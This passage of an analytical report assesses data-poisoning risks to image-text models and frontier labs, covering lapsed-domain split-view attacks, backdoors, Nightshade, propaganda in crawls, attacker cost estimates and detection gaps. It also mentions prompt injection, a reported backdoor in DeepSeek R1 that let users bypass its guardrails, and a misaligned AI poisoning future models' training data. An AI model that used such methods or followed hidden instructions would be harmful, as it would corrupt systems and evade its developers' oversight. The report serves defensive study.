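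Attacking an AI system while people are using it avoids all of these problems. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a technology journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that named him the best hot-dog eater in his profession. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. They presumably found the page through web search. Despite Schneier's title, they can hardly have learned the claim in training, because developers don't retrain and release large models overnight.

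The same is probably true of a Reddit group that, according to AdNews, has gathered 46,000 followers since January 2026. Its members posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies, and for a while the AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo included the claim. Reddit has left the group alone because it regards the posts as satire.

Similar shortcuts exist for images. An attacker can alter a single picture so that a model misreads it, as researchers did with Microsoft's and Google's captioning services. Attackers can also hide instructions in a web page or picture, which an AI assistant may follow as if its user had written them. Even the advertiser could act later in the process instead. *Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned* (2026) concerns hidden hints that make branding appear when someone edits a normal-looking picture with AI.

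| Attacker | Aim | Easier way to get much the same |
|---|---|---|
| Propagandist | Make chatbots repeat a false story | Publish pages that their web search will find |
| Advertiser or spammer | Make AI systems favour a product | Buy adverts, or write pages for AI search |
| Seller of banned goods | Get a photo past an image check | Alter the photo and try again |
| Thief | Make a company's AI assistant reveal data | Hide instructions in something it reads |
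| State | Control an important model | Break into the developer, or recruit an employee |
| Artist | Keep work out of training, or be paid for it | Block crawlers or sue, though neither is reliable |
| Saboteur | Make future models worse | Nothing equally cheap |

The easier methods have disadvantages. A developer can correct a search summary or block a web page in an afternoon, but removing a backdoor may require retraining the model. A backdoor could also work on every photo that contains the trigger, whereas an altered photo works only once. Poisoning makes the most sense for someone who wants a lasting effect and can tolerate a high chance of failure.

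### Why someone might do it anyway

The economic argument applies least to people who don't need a particular result. At 2022 prices, controlling tens of thousands of listed images for a year cost about $60, so a hobbyist who fails can try again with another list.

The attacker is also unlikely to be caught. Someone who takes over an abandoned website and fills it with odd pictures looks much like an ordinary domain speculator, and a developer would struggle to trace a model's misbehaviour back to those pictures. A state may value this deniability more than speed. It also protects activists, but their protest puts little pressure on anyone if nobody notices it.

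A saboteur doesn't care which company is affected or exactly what goes wrong, so many of the uncertainties that deter a seller of fireworks don't apply. But random mistakes in captions mostly cancel out, so a saboteur with only a few pictures has to target particular concepts, as Nightshade does, and then needs enough of the right captions or enough coordinated helpers. Indiscriminate poison is easier to make, but the saboteur needs much more of it, and developers are more likely to notice the damage.

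A rough calculation shows how much the attacker's aim matters. An attack is worth trying, in purely financial terms, if P × G is greater than C, where P is the chance of success, G the gain and C the cost. Suppose that someone plants a backdoor through lapsed domains in LAION-400M. All the figures below are illustrative, except that the number of downloads matches the minimum that Carlini and colleagues measured in 2022:

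- The attack costs $5,000, nearly all of it the attacker's time.
- People download the list 120 times in a year, and one download in ten leads to a trained model, which makes 12 models.
- For each model, the poison has a 30% chance of surviving the filters, then a 50% chance of being learned, then a 20% chance of lasting into the finished system. Multiplied together, these give 3%.

The saboteur counts any affected system as a success and can expect to affect 12 × 0.03 = 0.36 systems, at about $14,000 per affected system. That is a lot of money for a prankster but not for a committed campaigner. A saboteur who treats the work as a hobby and counts only the $60 for domains would pay about $170 per affected system.

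The fireworks seller needs to fool one particular marketplace. If there is a 1% chance that its image checker was built on one of the 12 models, the chance of success is 0.01 × 0.03, or 0.03%. Even if success were worth $200,000, the expected gain would be $60, against a cost of $5,000. Altering the photos directly might cost $500 in time and have a 50% chance of bringing in $20,000 before the marketplace noticed, for an expected profit of $9,500. A seller who understood these odds would therefore not choose poisoning.

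These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, but most changes to them would still leave a gap between the two attackers, because the seller has to hit one target. The saboteur's average is also misleading, because if most trainers use the same few filters, usually nothing would get through, but occasionally several models would be affected in the same year. The known users of these lists are mainly universities and open research projects, so many of the affected systems would have hardly any users.

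## Has anyone done it?

No documented case seems to meet all three conditions for a confirmed attack on an image-text model: someone planted poison on purpose, a developer trained on it, and the model's behaviour changed as a result. Several cases, mostly involving text, meet one or two of these conditions. The lack of a confirmed attack is reassuring only to the extent that people have looked for one.

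### A search for hijacked domains

Carlini and colleagues looked for split-view attacks in 2022. Lapsed domains had been open to abuse for years, and the attack was easy, so they thought someone might already have tried it. They treated a domain as suspicious if it had changed hands since the dataset came out and its images had changed too. They got the date of each domain's last purchase from public registration records, and found changed images by comparing later downloads with the originals.

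They had the original files for Conceptual Captions, so they could check every domain that hosted more than ten of its images. When they ignored minor changes such as resizing, only one domain showed both signs. A speculator had bought it and was answering every image request with an advertisement. An exact comparison of the files flagged two more domains, but these were false alarms. Both still had the same owners, whose registrations had lapsed for a while and who had re-encoded their images.

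The speculator probably didn't know that the domain appeared in a training set, but anyone who downloaded the dataset at that point would have received an advertisement paired with an old caption. So the mismatch that a split-view attacker would try to create also occurs in practice by accident.

LAION-400M was harder to check because LAION had kept only the CLIP embeddings of the original images. The researchers compared these with embeddings of their own downloads from April and August 2022, and counted an image as changed if the similarity was below 0.99 (identical images score 1). By August, 183 million of the 408 million images had changed, on 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains. They inspected a few thousand of those domains, including the 700 with the most changed images. Many still had their original owners, others were for sale, and none looked malicious.

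### How much the search could have missed

An attacker needs very few domains. The cheapest 0.01% of LAION-400M cost $60, which would buy six domains at about $10 a year each. If the researchers had picked 3,000 of the 4.2 million domains at random, they would have had about a 0.4% chance of picking at least one of those six.

That is too pessimistic, because the researchers deliberately included the 700 domains with the most changed images, and an attacker gets the best value from domains with many images. In this example, each of the six domains would host about 6,800 images. If that was enough to reach the top 700, the researchers would have inspected all six, but it may well not have been, since the list also includes large shops and image hosts.

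Some kinds of attack would have escaped the search entirely:

- Poison that was online when the dataset builder first visited, because those images never changed.
- Pictures swapped by a website's existing owner, or by someone who broke into the site, because the domain never changed hands.
- Very small attacks on Conceptual Captions. The search skipped domains with ten or fewer images, although three pairs, with captions of the attacker's choosing, were sometimes enough in Carlini and Terzis's experiments.
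- Anything after August 2022.

The cut-off date is probably the most serious limitation. The researchers didn't publicise the attack until early 2023, so their search covers the period when the fewest people knew about it.

Their price survey offers some separate evidence. In August 2022, domains covering tens of thousands of LAION-400M images were still on sale at ordinary prices. If many people had been buying domains to poison the dataset, they would have bought these first. A single attacker could still have bought a few others earlier, so the survey is stronger evidence against widespread poisoning than against a rare attack.

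The search should be easier to repeat now that the maintainers of both datasets publish hashes, although the hashes for LAION-400M came too late to reveal the earliest changes.

### Eight hundred birthday cakes

Huang and colleagues ran their outlier detector on the original Conceptual Captions. They examined the images instead of the domains' histories, so they could have found poison that was there from the start. They checked the highest-scoring images by hand and reported no deliberate attack, but they found the 798 similar birthday cakes with identical captions. These may have come from a stock-image seller offering a cake for every age.

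They concluded that the cakes had created an accidental backdoor, and that a public OpenCLIP model had learned it. Their evidence is the cake-like pattern that made this model choose the cake caption for nearly every test picture. They found the pattern by optimisation:

altered photo = m × pattern + (1 − m) × original photo

The mask m sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. Over 250 steps, the program adjusted the mask and the pattern to bring the altered photo's embedding closer to the cake caption's. It also penalised large masks and rough textures.

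However, optimisation can find a pattern that fools a model on many different photos even if the model has no backdoor. Huang and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They responded by repeating the search twice with the great white shark caption. The resulting patterns worked only 45% and 13% of the time, compared with 92% for the cake.

The details in their appendix make this check much less convincing:

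- The cake run started from one of the cake pictures, while the shark runs started from random noise. A fair comparison would have started from a picture of a shark.
- The two shark runs differed by 32 percentage points, so luck evidently matters a lot.
- They ran the check only on their own model. The public model, on which the cake pattern worked 98.9% of the time, had no comparison.
- They counted the 798 cakes in Conceptual Captions, but the public model was trained on Conceptual 12M, a different dataset. If the cakes are rare there, the high success rate would suggest that the method works whether or not a model has seen them repeatedly.

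The cake caption also accurately describes the cake pictures. If someone pastes something that looks like a cake over a photo of a dog, a model that answers "birthday cake" isn't entirely wrong.

The repeated pictures may well have strengthened the association, but the experiment doesn't show that they created a backdoor. A better test would be to remove the 798 pictures, retrain the model and run the same search from the same starting picture. Conceptual Captions is small enough to make this practical. If the new pattern still worked 90% of the time, the cakes in the training data would not explain its success.

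### Anti-AI text in the crawls

In text, deliberate attempts to interfere with AI training have reached public crawls. Zhang and colleagues collected web addresses that Reddit users had disclosed as running anti-AI tools, then checked what Common Crawl had stored from them. They found 564 distinct documents in the six crawls from January to June 2026. These came from three of the eight addresses they checked:

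| Source | Main purpose | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Nepenthes | Waste crawlers' time | 495 |
| A blogger's home-made tool | Waste crawlers' time | 55 |
| Poison Fountain | Corrupt training data | 14 |

Nepenthes and the blogger's tool are tarpits, which trap a crawler in an endless maze of machine-generated pages. Only 14 of the documents came from Poison Fountain.

The tools' developers run all three sources. Zhang and colleagues also checked one independent website that had deployed Poison Fountain and found no record of it in Common Crawl. That result is weak evidence about the project's other helpers, because a website owner who secretly feeds poison to crawlers has little reason to announce it on Reddit. Poison Fountain also generates new text for every request, so researchers can't find its output by searching for copies of a known page.

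A page in Common Crawl doesn't necessarily end up in a training set. To see whether any did, Zhang and colleagues searched FineWeb, a public training set for language models built from Common Crawl. Of the three sources, only Nepenthes had pages in crawls old enough for FineWeb to include. The researchers scanned more than 443 million FineWeb documents from two crawls that had captured 36 Nepenthes pages, and found one of those pages. This was roughly what they expected, because about 3% of the archived Nepenthes pages passed their reconstruction of FineWeb's filters.

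Poison Fountain's output survived filtering better than the tarpit's. Its code passed a public filter almost as often as real code, and its text passed three public sets of filters at rates of 0.1%, 13% and 51%. The filters mostly rejected the text because it looked like technical documentation, and the rule responsible rejected genuine documentation even more often. Filtering barely reduced the share of defective code. Of the code samples that people checked, 66.5% were defective before filtering, as were 65.2% of those that survived it.

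Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model on any of this material. Fourteen documents are unlikely to have much effect, because they are far fewer than the 250 used to plant a backdoor in experiments and, unlike those, don't all teach the same response.

The study also left out image tools such as Nightshade, which is probably the most likely source of deliberate poison in image datasets. Nobody yet knows how many Nightshade images have reached a training set.

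### Propaganda in the crawls

Propaganda has reached Common Crawl in much larger quantities. *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit by DFRLab, a research group at the US think tank Atlantic Council, found about 40,000 English-language pages from the pro-Russian Pravda network in the archive by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier.

This is still a tiny fraction of an archive that grows by about two billion pages a month. But the network concentrates on a few subjects, so its articles could make up a large share of a model's training data on an obscure claim.

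DFRLab couldn't test whether Pravda had influenced a model. It used Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta whose knowledge ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. Instead, it tested older material by giving the model the opening of a text and seeing whether it could continue it:

- The model reproduced an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word. The article spread a false story about biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times in 2023.
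- It also reproduced a press release from a Chinese state broadcaster almost word for word.
- It reproduced nothing from a website belonging to Doppelgänger, a Russian influence operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.
- It reproduced no articles from the websites of Glassbridge, a pro-China network. Those sites load their articles with scripts that Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run, so the archive contained only empty pages.

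Near-verbatim recall is good evidence that a text was in the training data, probably many times. It doesn't show that the model would repeat the claim when asked about laboratories in Ukraine, since a model can reproduce an article and still label it false. RT presumably wrote the article for human readers, so it would count as poisoning only if someone spread it to influence models.

The Doppelgänger result is hard to interpret too. Models mainly memorise texts that they see repeatedly, so this model could have learned from thousands of different pages without being able to reproduce any of them. Or Meta's filters might have removed the pages.

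DFRLab goes further than this evidence allows when it says that Pravda's pages "will almost certainly skew" future models' answers. Chatbots already repeat some of the network's stories, but perhaps only because they find the stories through web search.

The audit also matters for image-text models, because anyone building a new list from recent crawls might collect Pravda's pictures and captions. But recaptioning would remove most of the propaganda.

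### What official bodies say

Official documents take web-scale poisoning seriously, but their statements about it mostly concern what attackers could do. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of the NIST taxonomy, says that attackers can manipulate training data, including the internet data used for large models, but that statement doesn't report a case of anyone doing so.

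The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme on backdoored models, calls web-scale poisoning "theoretically feasible and increasingly practical". For this it cites the paper by Carlini and colleagues and a conference talk by Will Pearce, a co-author of that paper. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, the 2025 International AI Safety Report highlights the 250-document result, which also comes from an experiment. Agreement among official reports that cite the same few studies adds little evidence about how often attacks happen.

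MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a regularly updated catalogue of attacks on AI systems, comes closest to claiming that real cases exist. The July 2026 version gives training data poisoning its highest grade, "realized", which ranks above "feasible" and "demonstrated". But it defines the technique very broadly, to include changing labels, manipulating user feedback and tampering with small fine-tuning datasets, so the grade doesn't imply that anyone has poisoned a web-scale image dataset. The same version grades "Poison AI Model", which includes changing a model's behaviour by training it on poisoned data, as only "demonstrated".

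ATLAS also separates real incidents from research in its case studies. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes them, labels the split-view study an "exercise" and a 2020 case involving VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files, an "incident". The VirusTotal case did not involve image-text models.

### Demonstrations counted as incidents

Popular accounts are often less careful about this distinction. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, written for an Israeli security think tank, presents four "prominent real-world" cases:

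| Case | What happened | Real attack? | Did it change a model through web-scale training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Twitter users got a Microsoft chatbot to post racist messages | Yes | No, it was learning from live conversations |
| LAION and Wikipedia, 2023 | Researchers measured how much they could have poisoned | No | No |
| Pravda network | Websites spread pro-Russian stories, including through Wikipedia | Yes, as propaganda | Unknown |
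| Warfarin, 2018 | Researchers poisoned an experimental model that predicted drug doses | No | No |

Hershkovitz makes clear in the individual descriptions that the LAION and warfarin cases were research, but the introduction to the list attributes the LAION case to "technically sophisticated adversaries". Carlini and colleagues carried out the LAION research, and they did not poison any data that anyone else could download.

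The warfarin figures are alarming, with the doses for 75% of patients changing by an average of 93%. But the researchers used an existing dataset in a controlled study, so no patient received the wrong dose.

Attackers did succeed against a deployed system, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company shut down within about 16 hours of its launch. But they could talk to Tay directly and see the results at once, so their success is weak evidence that someone could plant pictures on the web and influence a model a year later. Microsoft also never disclosed exactly which weakness they exploited.

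The Pravda entry is the hardest to classify. Investigators found more than 1,900 links to the network across 44 language editions of Wikipedia, which shows a serious effort to place its material where AI developers might collect it. Hershkovitz infers that the operation "successfully poisons AI training data", citing chatbots' answers as evidence. But if the chatbots found the material through web search, their answers don't show that training on it changed a model.

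*Data poisoning*, a guide from the security company Vectra AI, also mixes up different kinds of evidence. It calls the threat "no longer theoretical", citing malware that researchers found in a popular model repository in May 2026 and a laboratory study of medical misinformation. Such malware is dangerous, but it can harm whoever opens the file even if no one has poisoned any training data. The guide does acknowledge that none of the sources it checked gave a figure for how often poisoning happens.

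### What the silence is worth

The lack of confirmed cases should lower one's estimate of the threat only to the extent that a successful attack would have become public. Let p be the probability one would have given, before considering the silence, that a successful attack has already happened. Let d be the chance that the public would have heard about it. Then:

P(attack, given silence) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

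Suppose p is 30%. The silence then reduces the estimate to about 8% if d is 80%, but only to 29% if d is 5%. So most disagreement about what the silence means should be about d.

For some attacks, d is high. If a popular image generator started drawing cats whenever people asked for dogs, millions of users could notice. The lack of such reports is therefore good evidence that Nightshade hasn't broken any common concept in a popular generator. Activists would also want to publicise a success, although they might not know they had one.

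For a backdoor planted for profit, d could be close to zero, because the attacker wants to keep it secret and nobody else knows the trigger. Targeted poisoning isn't much easier to spot. If an image-search tool labeled a restaurant as an abandoned building, the owner would probably assume it was an ordinary mistake, since these models make plenty of them.

Outsiders usually can't investigate further, because many companies keep their training data secret. A company that finds poison can delete it without telling anyone, and announcing it might reveal what the company trains on and raise questions about copyright. Even public datasets get little scrutiny. Conceptual Captions came out in 2018, but Huang and colleagues didn't report its 798 birthday cakes until 2025.

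The lack of public reports is better evidence against many successful attacks than against a few. If each attack had an independent 2% chance of becoming public, ten would all stay hidden 82% of the time, but two hundred would only about 2% of the time. Assuming independence probably makes this evidence look stronger than it is, because if nobody is looking, all two hundred could go unnoticed for the same reason.

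In the formula, a lack of reported attacks can lower the estimate or leave it unchanged, but can never raise it, so it shouldn't be treated as a sign that attackers are skilled at hiding. For hidden backdoors, it leaves the estimate roughly unchanged. That estimate has to rest on other evidence, such as how few attackers have a good reason to choose this method and how many steps have to go right.

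The lack of reported attacks would be more informative if more people looked for them, and some of that searching would take little effort. Someone who already has a large collection of web images could use Foerster and colleagues' Nightshade detector to count the treated images in it. Someone could also check who has bought the lapsed domains in LAION-400M since 2022 and what those domains now return.

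## How exposed are frontier labs that use curated and proprietary data?

Anyone can search LAION-400M or Conceptual Captions for poison because both are public, but only the companies themselves can search the training data of Claude, GPT or Gemini. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, describe their training data only in outline. They still train on images from the open web, according to these descriptions, mixed with licensed, private and synthetic ones. This mix makes the labs a poor target for an attacker who buys expired domains, but they may be a better target than a university group for an attacker who publishes new pages.

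### What the labs disclose

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data. Blankvoort and Pandit (2026) found that, more than six months after the official template came out, none of the major developers had published a summary. Enforcement began in August 2026. The AI Accountability Lab's online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80 summaries and 46 models that seem to need one but don't have it.

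In their public summaries of training data, five companies each report more than a billion training images, the highest band on the form. The summaries are OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2.6 / 2.6-Flash* (2026), Midjourney's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) and Adobe's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) for its image generator Firefly.

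| Developer | Crawled images | Public image datasets | Licensed or private images | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes, unnamed | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes, unnamed | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Wikipedia and others | Yes | Yes |
| Midjourney | Yes | Yes, unnamed | Yes | Yes |
| Adobe | No | OpenImages and others | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI and Microsoft both say they collect alt text with images, so their models learn partly from the same kind of data as CLIP did.

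Google discloses less. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, mentions photographs, diagrams, crawled websites, users' chats and synthetic data, but names no datasets where the form asks for large public ones. Google has released the weights of its vision-language model Gemma 4, but AI Accountability Lab found that the summary for that model hardly differs from the one for Gemini 3 Pro.

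None of these companies discloses what share of its images comes from the open web, and their answers would look the same whether it was 5% or 95%. They also keep most of their suppliers secret. Microsoft says its image deals are confidential. Midjourney gives a similar answer when asked on the form for the name of its crawler, which suggests that another company does some of the crawling.

The system cards that labs publish with new models add little information about training data. In the system card for Claude Fable 5, for example, Anthropic describes a "proprietary mix" of public web data, public and private datasets, and synthetic data.

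Anything more specific about the leading chatbots is inference. Web pictures probably still make up a large share of their training images, since licensed collections rarely reach a billion images. The labs probably also rewrite many captions, as most makers of image generators do, though Microsoft is the only company in the table that directly reports "extensive recaptioning".

### Why the change should help

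Using curated and proprietary data helps most clearly against split-view poisoning, which depends on a link that a trainer will follow later. An image library can deliver the files themselves, which leaves no link to hijack. A lab's own crawler can save a picture and its caption at about the same time, so someone who buys the domain a year later can't change the lab's copy.

Some developers train only on licensed images. Getty Images' *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* describes a generator trained on 479 million such images, slightly more than LAION-400M contains. An attacker can't poison such a collection by putting up a web page.

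The labs that do crawl the web discard much of what they collect. Microsoft lists filters for duplicates, watermarks, image quality, attractiveness and safety. Recaptioning corrects most false captions on the remaining pictures. A frontier model then goes through much more training. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, even brief instruction tuning removed most of a planted preference from the larger models. Nobody has shown whether a frontier lab's much longer training would do the same to a backdoor in images.

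Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting poisoned data into the training set, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned web page could add more poison by making the page longer. It also considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poison first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. This is a good argument, but the advantage helps only developers who look for poison.

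### What an attacker can still reach

Even poisoning through lapsed domains may still work to some extent. OpenAI and Anthropic both train on public datasets of images and captions, and neither says whether it downloads the images from links or checks their hashes.

A lab that builds a private list of image URLs from Common Crawl can have the same weakness as LAION's users, because it has to fetch the pictures later. Anthropic trains on Common Crawl and on "interleaved text and images from websites", but doesn't say whether its own crawler, ClaudeBot, collected all those images. An attacker wouldn't have the lab's list, but could reasonably guess that it includes a domain with thousands of images on the LAION and DataComp lists, since those were built from Common Crawl too.

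New web pages are a bigger gap. OpenAI publishes the name and internet addresses of its crawler, GPTBot, partly so that website owners can control what it collects. An attacker who runs a website can use the same information to see that OpenAI has collected a poisoned picture, whereas one who poisons a public list can't tell which downloads will lead to a product. It remains unknown whether a collected picture then survives filtering.

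Attackers may also have to wait less time for a result. OpenAI crawled the web for GPT-6 Astra until May 2026 and released the model in the EU on 3 September. Anthropic crawled the web for Claude Opus 5 until July 2026, the month it released the model. The newest pages may have played only a small part in training, but a picture posted in spring could plausibly influence a major product by autumn. CommonPool, by contrast, contains links from pages that Common Crawl archived in 2022 or earlier.

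An attacker doesn't need a website, because many training images come from platforms where anyone can open an account. Microsoft says its crawl is "skewed towards a handful of large social platforms and hosts". Adobe didn't use a crawler, but it downloaded public-domain pictures, and the only source it names is the photo-sharing site Flickr. Image libraries that sell pictures from outside contributors have a similar weakness. They check for things like copyright and technical quality, so a reviewer would have little reason to reject a sharp, legal photo of a toy with an orange sticker on it.

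Quality filters can increase the share of training data that comes from sites that accept uploads. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, studied the model that LAION used to score how attractive pictures are. Among English-captioned pictures that scored at least 4.5, the 25 most common domains supplied about 36% of the images, and most of those domains were shops, stock-image sites and web hosts. At 6.5 and above, the top 25 supplied about 52%, and sites where artists and photographers post their own work, such as DeviantArt and Flickr, became prominent.

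The benefit of adding licensed data depends on whether an attack needs a certain number of poisoned examples or a certain share of the dataset. If a few hundred examples are enough, as the 250-document result for text suggests, adding a billion clean pictures would not make the attack harder. Halving the number of web pictures would only force the attacker to post about twice as many poisoned ones. If the attacker instead needs to poison 0.01% of the data, adding a billion clean pictures would mean getting another 100,000 poisoned ones into the training set.

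### Synthetic data, contractors and users

Synthetic data can't contain poison from a web page directly, but it can pass on the faults of the model that made it. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate some of the training data for GPT-6 Astra. If one of these models had learned from poisoned data to favour a certain brand, the preference could show up in thousands of generated examples that the attacker didn't write.

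A backdoor should be harder to pass on through synthetic data, because it does nothing without its trigger. A model that calls any photo with an orange sticker a toy will still write accurate captions for pictures without the sticker. It would spread the error only if the lab used it to caption pictures that already had the sticker, and an attacker would have to plant those separately. So synthetic data mainly risks passing on general biases, which are also easier for a lab to notice.

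Attackers could also poison the data used in later training. OpenAI says its vendors help create training examples, some written by experienced professionals. These datasets are much smaller than a web crawl, so each example can matter more, as in the *Shadowcast* experiments. A malicious contractor who writes or rates these examples doesn't need to get past a crawler, and the lab has paid for the data expecting it to be good.

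Labs haven't always treated this as a serious risk. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic admitted that its February 2026 risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The company has since raised its estimate of the risk its models posed at that time from very low to low. The incident involved missing safety filters on contractor chats, and there is no suggestion that any contractor poisoned data.

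Ordinary users can contribute training data too. OpenAI may train on pictures people share with ChatGPT, depending on their privacy settings, and Midjourney trains on its users' prompts and preferences. Anthropic reports that text is the only user data it trains on, and Microsoft says it used no user data for its image model. A lab can limit how much any one account contributes, so this route looks less promising for an attacker than a job with a vendor.

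The table shows how three of the changes affect each way in:

| Way in | No public list of links | Licensed image files | Rewritten captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapsed domains | Mostly blocks it | Blocks it | Corrects most false captions |
| New web pages | No effect | Blocks it | Corrects most false captions |
| Uploads to platforms | No effect | Little effect if the library takes outside contributions | Corrects most false captions |
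| Contractors | No effect | No effect | Little effect |
| Insiders | No effect | No effect | Little effect |

Licensing helps only with the images a lab licenses. Rewriting captions does little against clean-label poison or images designed to fool the captioning model. None of these changes protects much against contractors and insiders (the bottom two rows), because they can supply poisoned data after the steps that would have caught it.

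### Does secrecy help?

Keeping training data secret makes an attack harder to plan. An attacker targeting LAION-400M can look up the captions, count the images on each domain and rehearse on a copy of the data. To poison GPT, the attacker has to guess which pages OpenAI will keep, how it will caption their images and how much other data will dilute them.

But Taylor and colleagues note that companies have used LAION's public scoring model to select images for their internal datasets. An attacker who correctly guessed that a lab used this model could check in advance how it would score an image. Graf and colleagues' simulated commenters didn't know what any lab would collect, but still got about 0.13% of their attempts through. Secrecy makes each attempt less likely to succeed, but that matters less when an attacker can easily make many.

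A lab's filtering methods can also leak. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a fictional case in which spies steal an engineer's password, learn how a company filters its data, and then flood public code repositories with poison designed to pass the filters. The case concerns code, but the same approach could work with images. A state that can break into a lab may find it easier to poison the training data directly. It would plant poison in public sources only if it could read the lab's files but not change them, or if it wanted the data to look like something the lab had found by itself.

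The main drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't check the data. Huang and colleagues could find the birthday cakes in Conceptual Captions only because that dataset is public. If a lab's private collection contains something similar, only the lab can find it. Banerjee and Aarne propose auditable records of what data a developer used and where it came from. An inspector could read these in confidence, so they wouldn't have to be public to be useful.

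According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU summaries are meant to help rightsholders, such as artists and publishers, work out what content a developer used. A sentence about "publicly available" images may be of some use to them, but it is almost useless for investigating an attack, because an investigator needs to know which copy of which picture the lab trained on.

### Do labs test for poison?

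In their summaries, none of the six companies mentions checking for poisoned data. The filters they describe are for quality, safety, privacy, copyright or illegal content. The omission is only weak evidence that they don't check, because the form has no question about poisoning and a company might prefer not to describe its defences.

Some evidence suggests that labs take the problem seriously. Anthropic helped run the largest published experiment on poisoning language models. One of its risk reports also lists "Poisoning the training data of future models" among the ways a misaligned AI system, one with goals its developers didn't intend, could cause harm. Such a system is a different attacker from a stranger with a website, but a lab that screened its training data for poisoning by one would probably catch some poisoning by the other.

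A lab can study the threat without testing its finished products for it. In a convincing test, an outside team would plant harmless markers on the web, the lab would follow its normal process, and the team would then check whether the released model had learned the markers. Similarly, Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the US government organise exercises in which security companies try to poison frontier models. They consider data auditing and model auditing significantly underdeveloped.

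They also report what may be the closest case to a real test on a leading model, although it involved only text. They write that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek's R1 by placing malicious text in public code repositories that the company used for training, which let users bypass the model's safety guardrails. If this report is accurate, the case meets all three conditions for a confirmed attack.

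However, their source is an article that Pliny co-wrote, and DeepSeek hasn't published R1's training data, so outsiders can't confirm that the text was in it. If the model had web search during the test, it could also have read the text while answering. Anyone with enough hardware could check that second possibility fairly easily by running R1 offline, because DeepSeek released the model's weights. Outsiders can't run the same check on Claude, GPT or Gemini.

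### Compared with universities, start-ups and open projects

Frontier labs have their largest advantage against poisoning through lapsed domains. A university group that kept the best 30% of image-text pairs would train on about 300 of the 1,000 swapped images in Carlini and colleagues' simulated attack.

Suppose that a lab's private list contains a fifth of the same links, and that there is a 50% chance the lab downloads the images after the attacker has bought the domains. Suppose too that the lab, like the first trainer, keeps 30% of the images, and that its new captions correct nine errors in ten. On average it would train on three poisoned images. The figures for the lab are invented, and the actual number could easily be 30 or zero, but the gap is large enough that it would remain even if the figures were quite wrong.

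Frontier labs may be more exposed than university groups to poisoned pictures on new pages. A lab that crawls the web until a few months before release can collect a picture posted on a new page this year, while a university group that trains on a list of image links from 2023 can't, however badly it filters its data. The lab will probably filter the picture better and rewrite its caption, so it isn't clear which is more exposed overall. An open project that builds its list from recent crawls and uses only simple filters looks more exposed than either.

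Start-ups' exposure is the hardest to judge. Those that build a product on CommonPool are about as exposed as a university. Others no longer describe their training data in detail. Stability AI trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on LAION-Aesthetics, but Taylor and colleagues note that in 2024 it said only that a newer version used a "wide variety" of data, including synthetic and filtered public data. A small company can be as secretive as a frontier lab without being able to afford the same filters. In that case, neither the company nor anyone else is likely to find the poison.

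Developers that train only on licensed images are probably the least exposed to web poisoning, whatever their size, but they have to trust their suppliers.

Frontier labs lose their advantage when the attacker is a contractor or an insider. They buy more data from outside vendors than a university group does, and many more people want to influence their models. They can also afford better security, so they aren't necessarily easier to attack this way. But a well-funded attacker targeting a particular frontier model would probably have a better chance by getting a job at a data vendor than by buying lapsed domains.

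## What does the reuse of open CLIP checkpoints add to the risk?

Developers who build on an open CLIP encoder depend on the scraped images it was trained on, even if they never train on scraped images themselves. Their own filters can't help, because someone else has already trained the encoder. Reuse also gives attackers a second option, tampering with a finished checkpoint and uploading it.

### Where the checkpoints are

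Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, list content moderation, dataset filtering, robotics and autonomous perception among the real-world uses of CLIP. Some well-known systems that use CLIP-type encoders are:

| System | Job of the encoder | Whose encoder | Trained on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | Reads the prompt | OpenAI's CLIP | OpenAI's private 400 million pairs |
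| Stable Diffusion 2 | Reads the prompt | OpenCLIP | Part of LAION-5B |
| Stable Diffusion's safety filter | Recognises sexual content | OpenAI's CLIP | As above |
| LLaVA-1.5 (chatbot) | Reads pictures | OpenAI's CLIP | As above |
| Qwen3-VL (chatbot) | Reads pictures | Google's SigLIP 2 | Google's private web collection |
| LAION-5B, English part | Selects image-caption pairs | OpenAI's CLIP | As above |
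| LAION-Aesthetics Predictor | Scores how attractive pictures are | OpenAI's CLIP | As above |

OpenAI's models account for five of the seven rows, although the company released the last of them in 2022.

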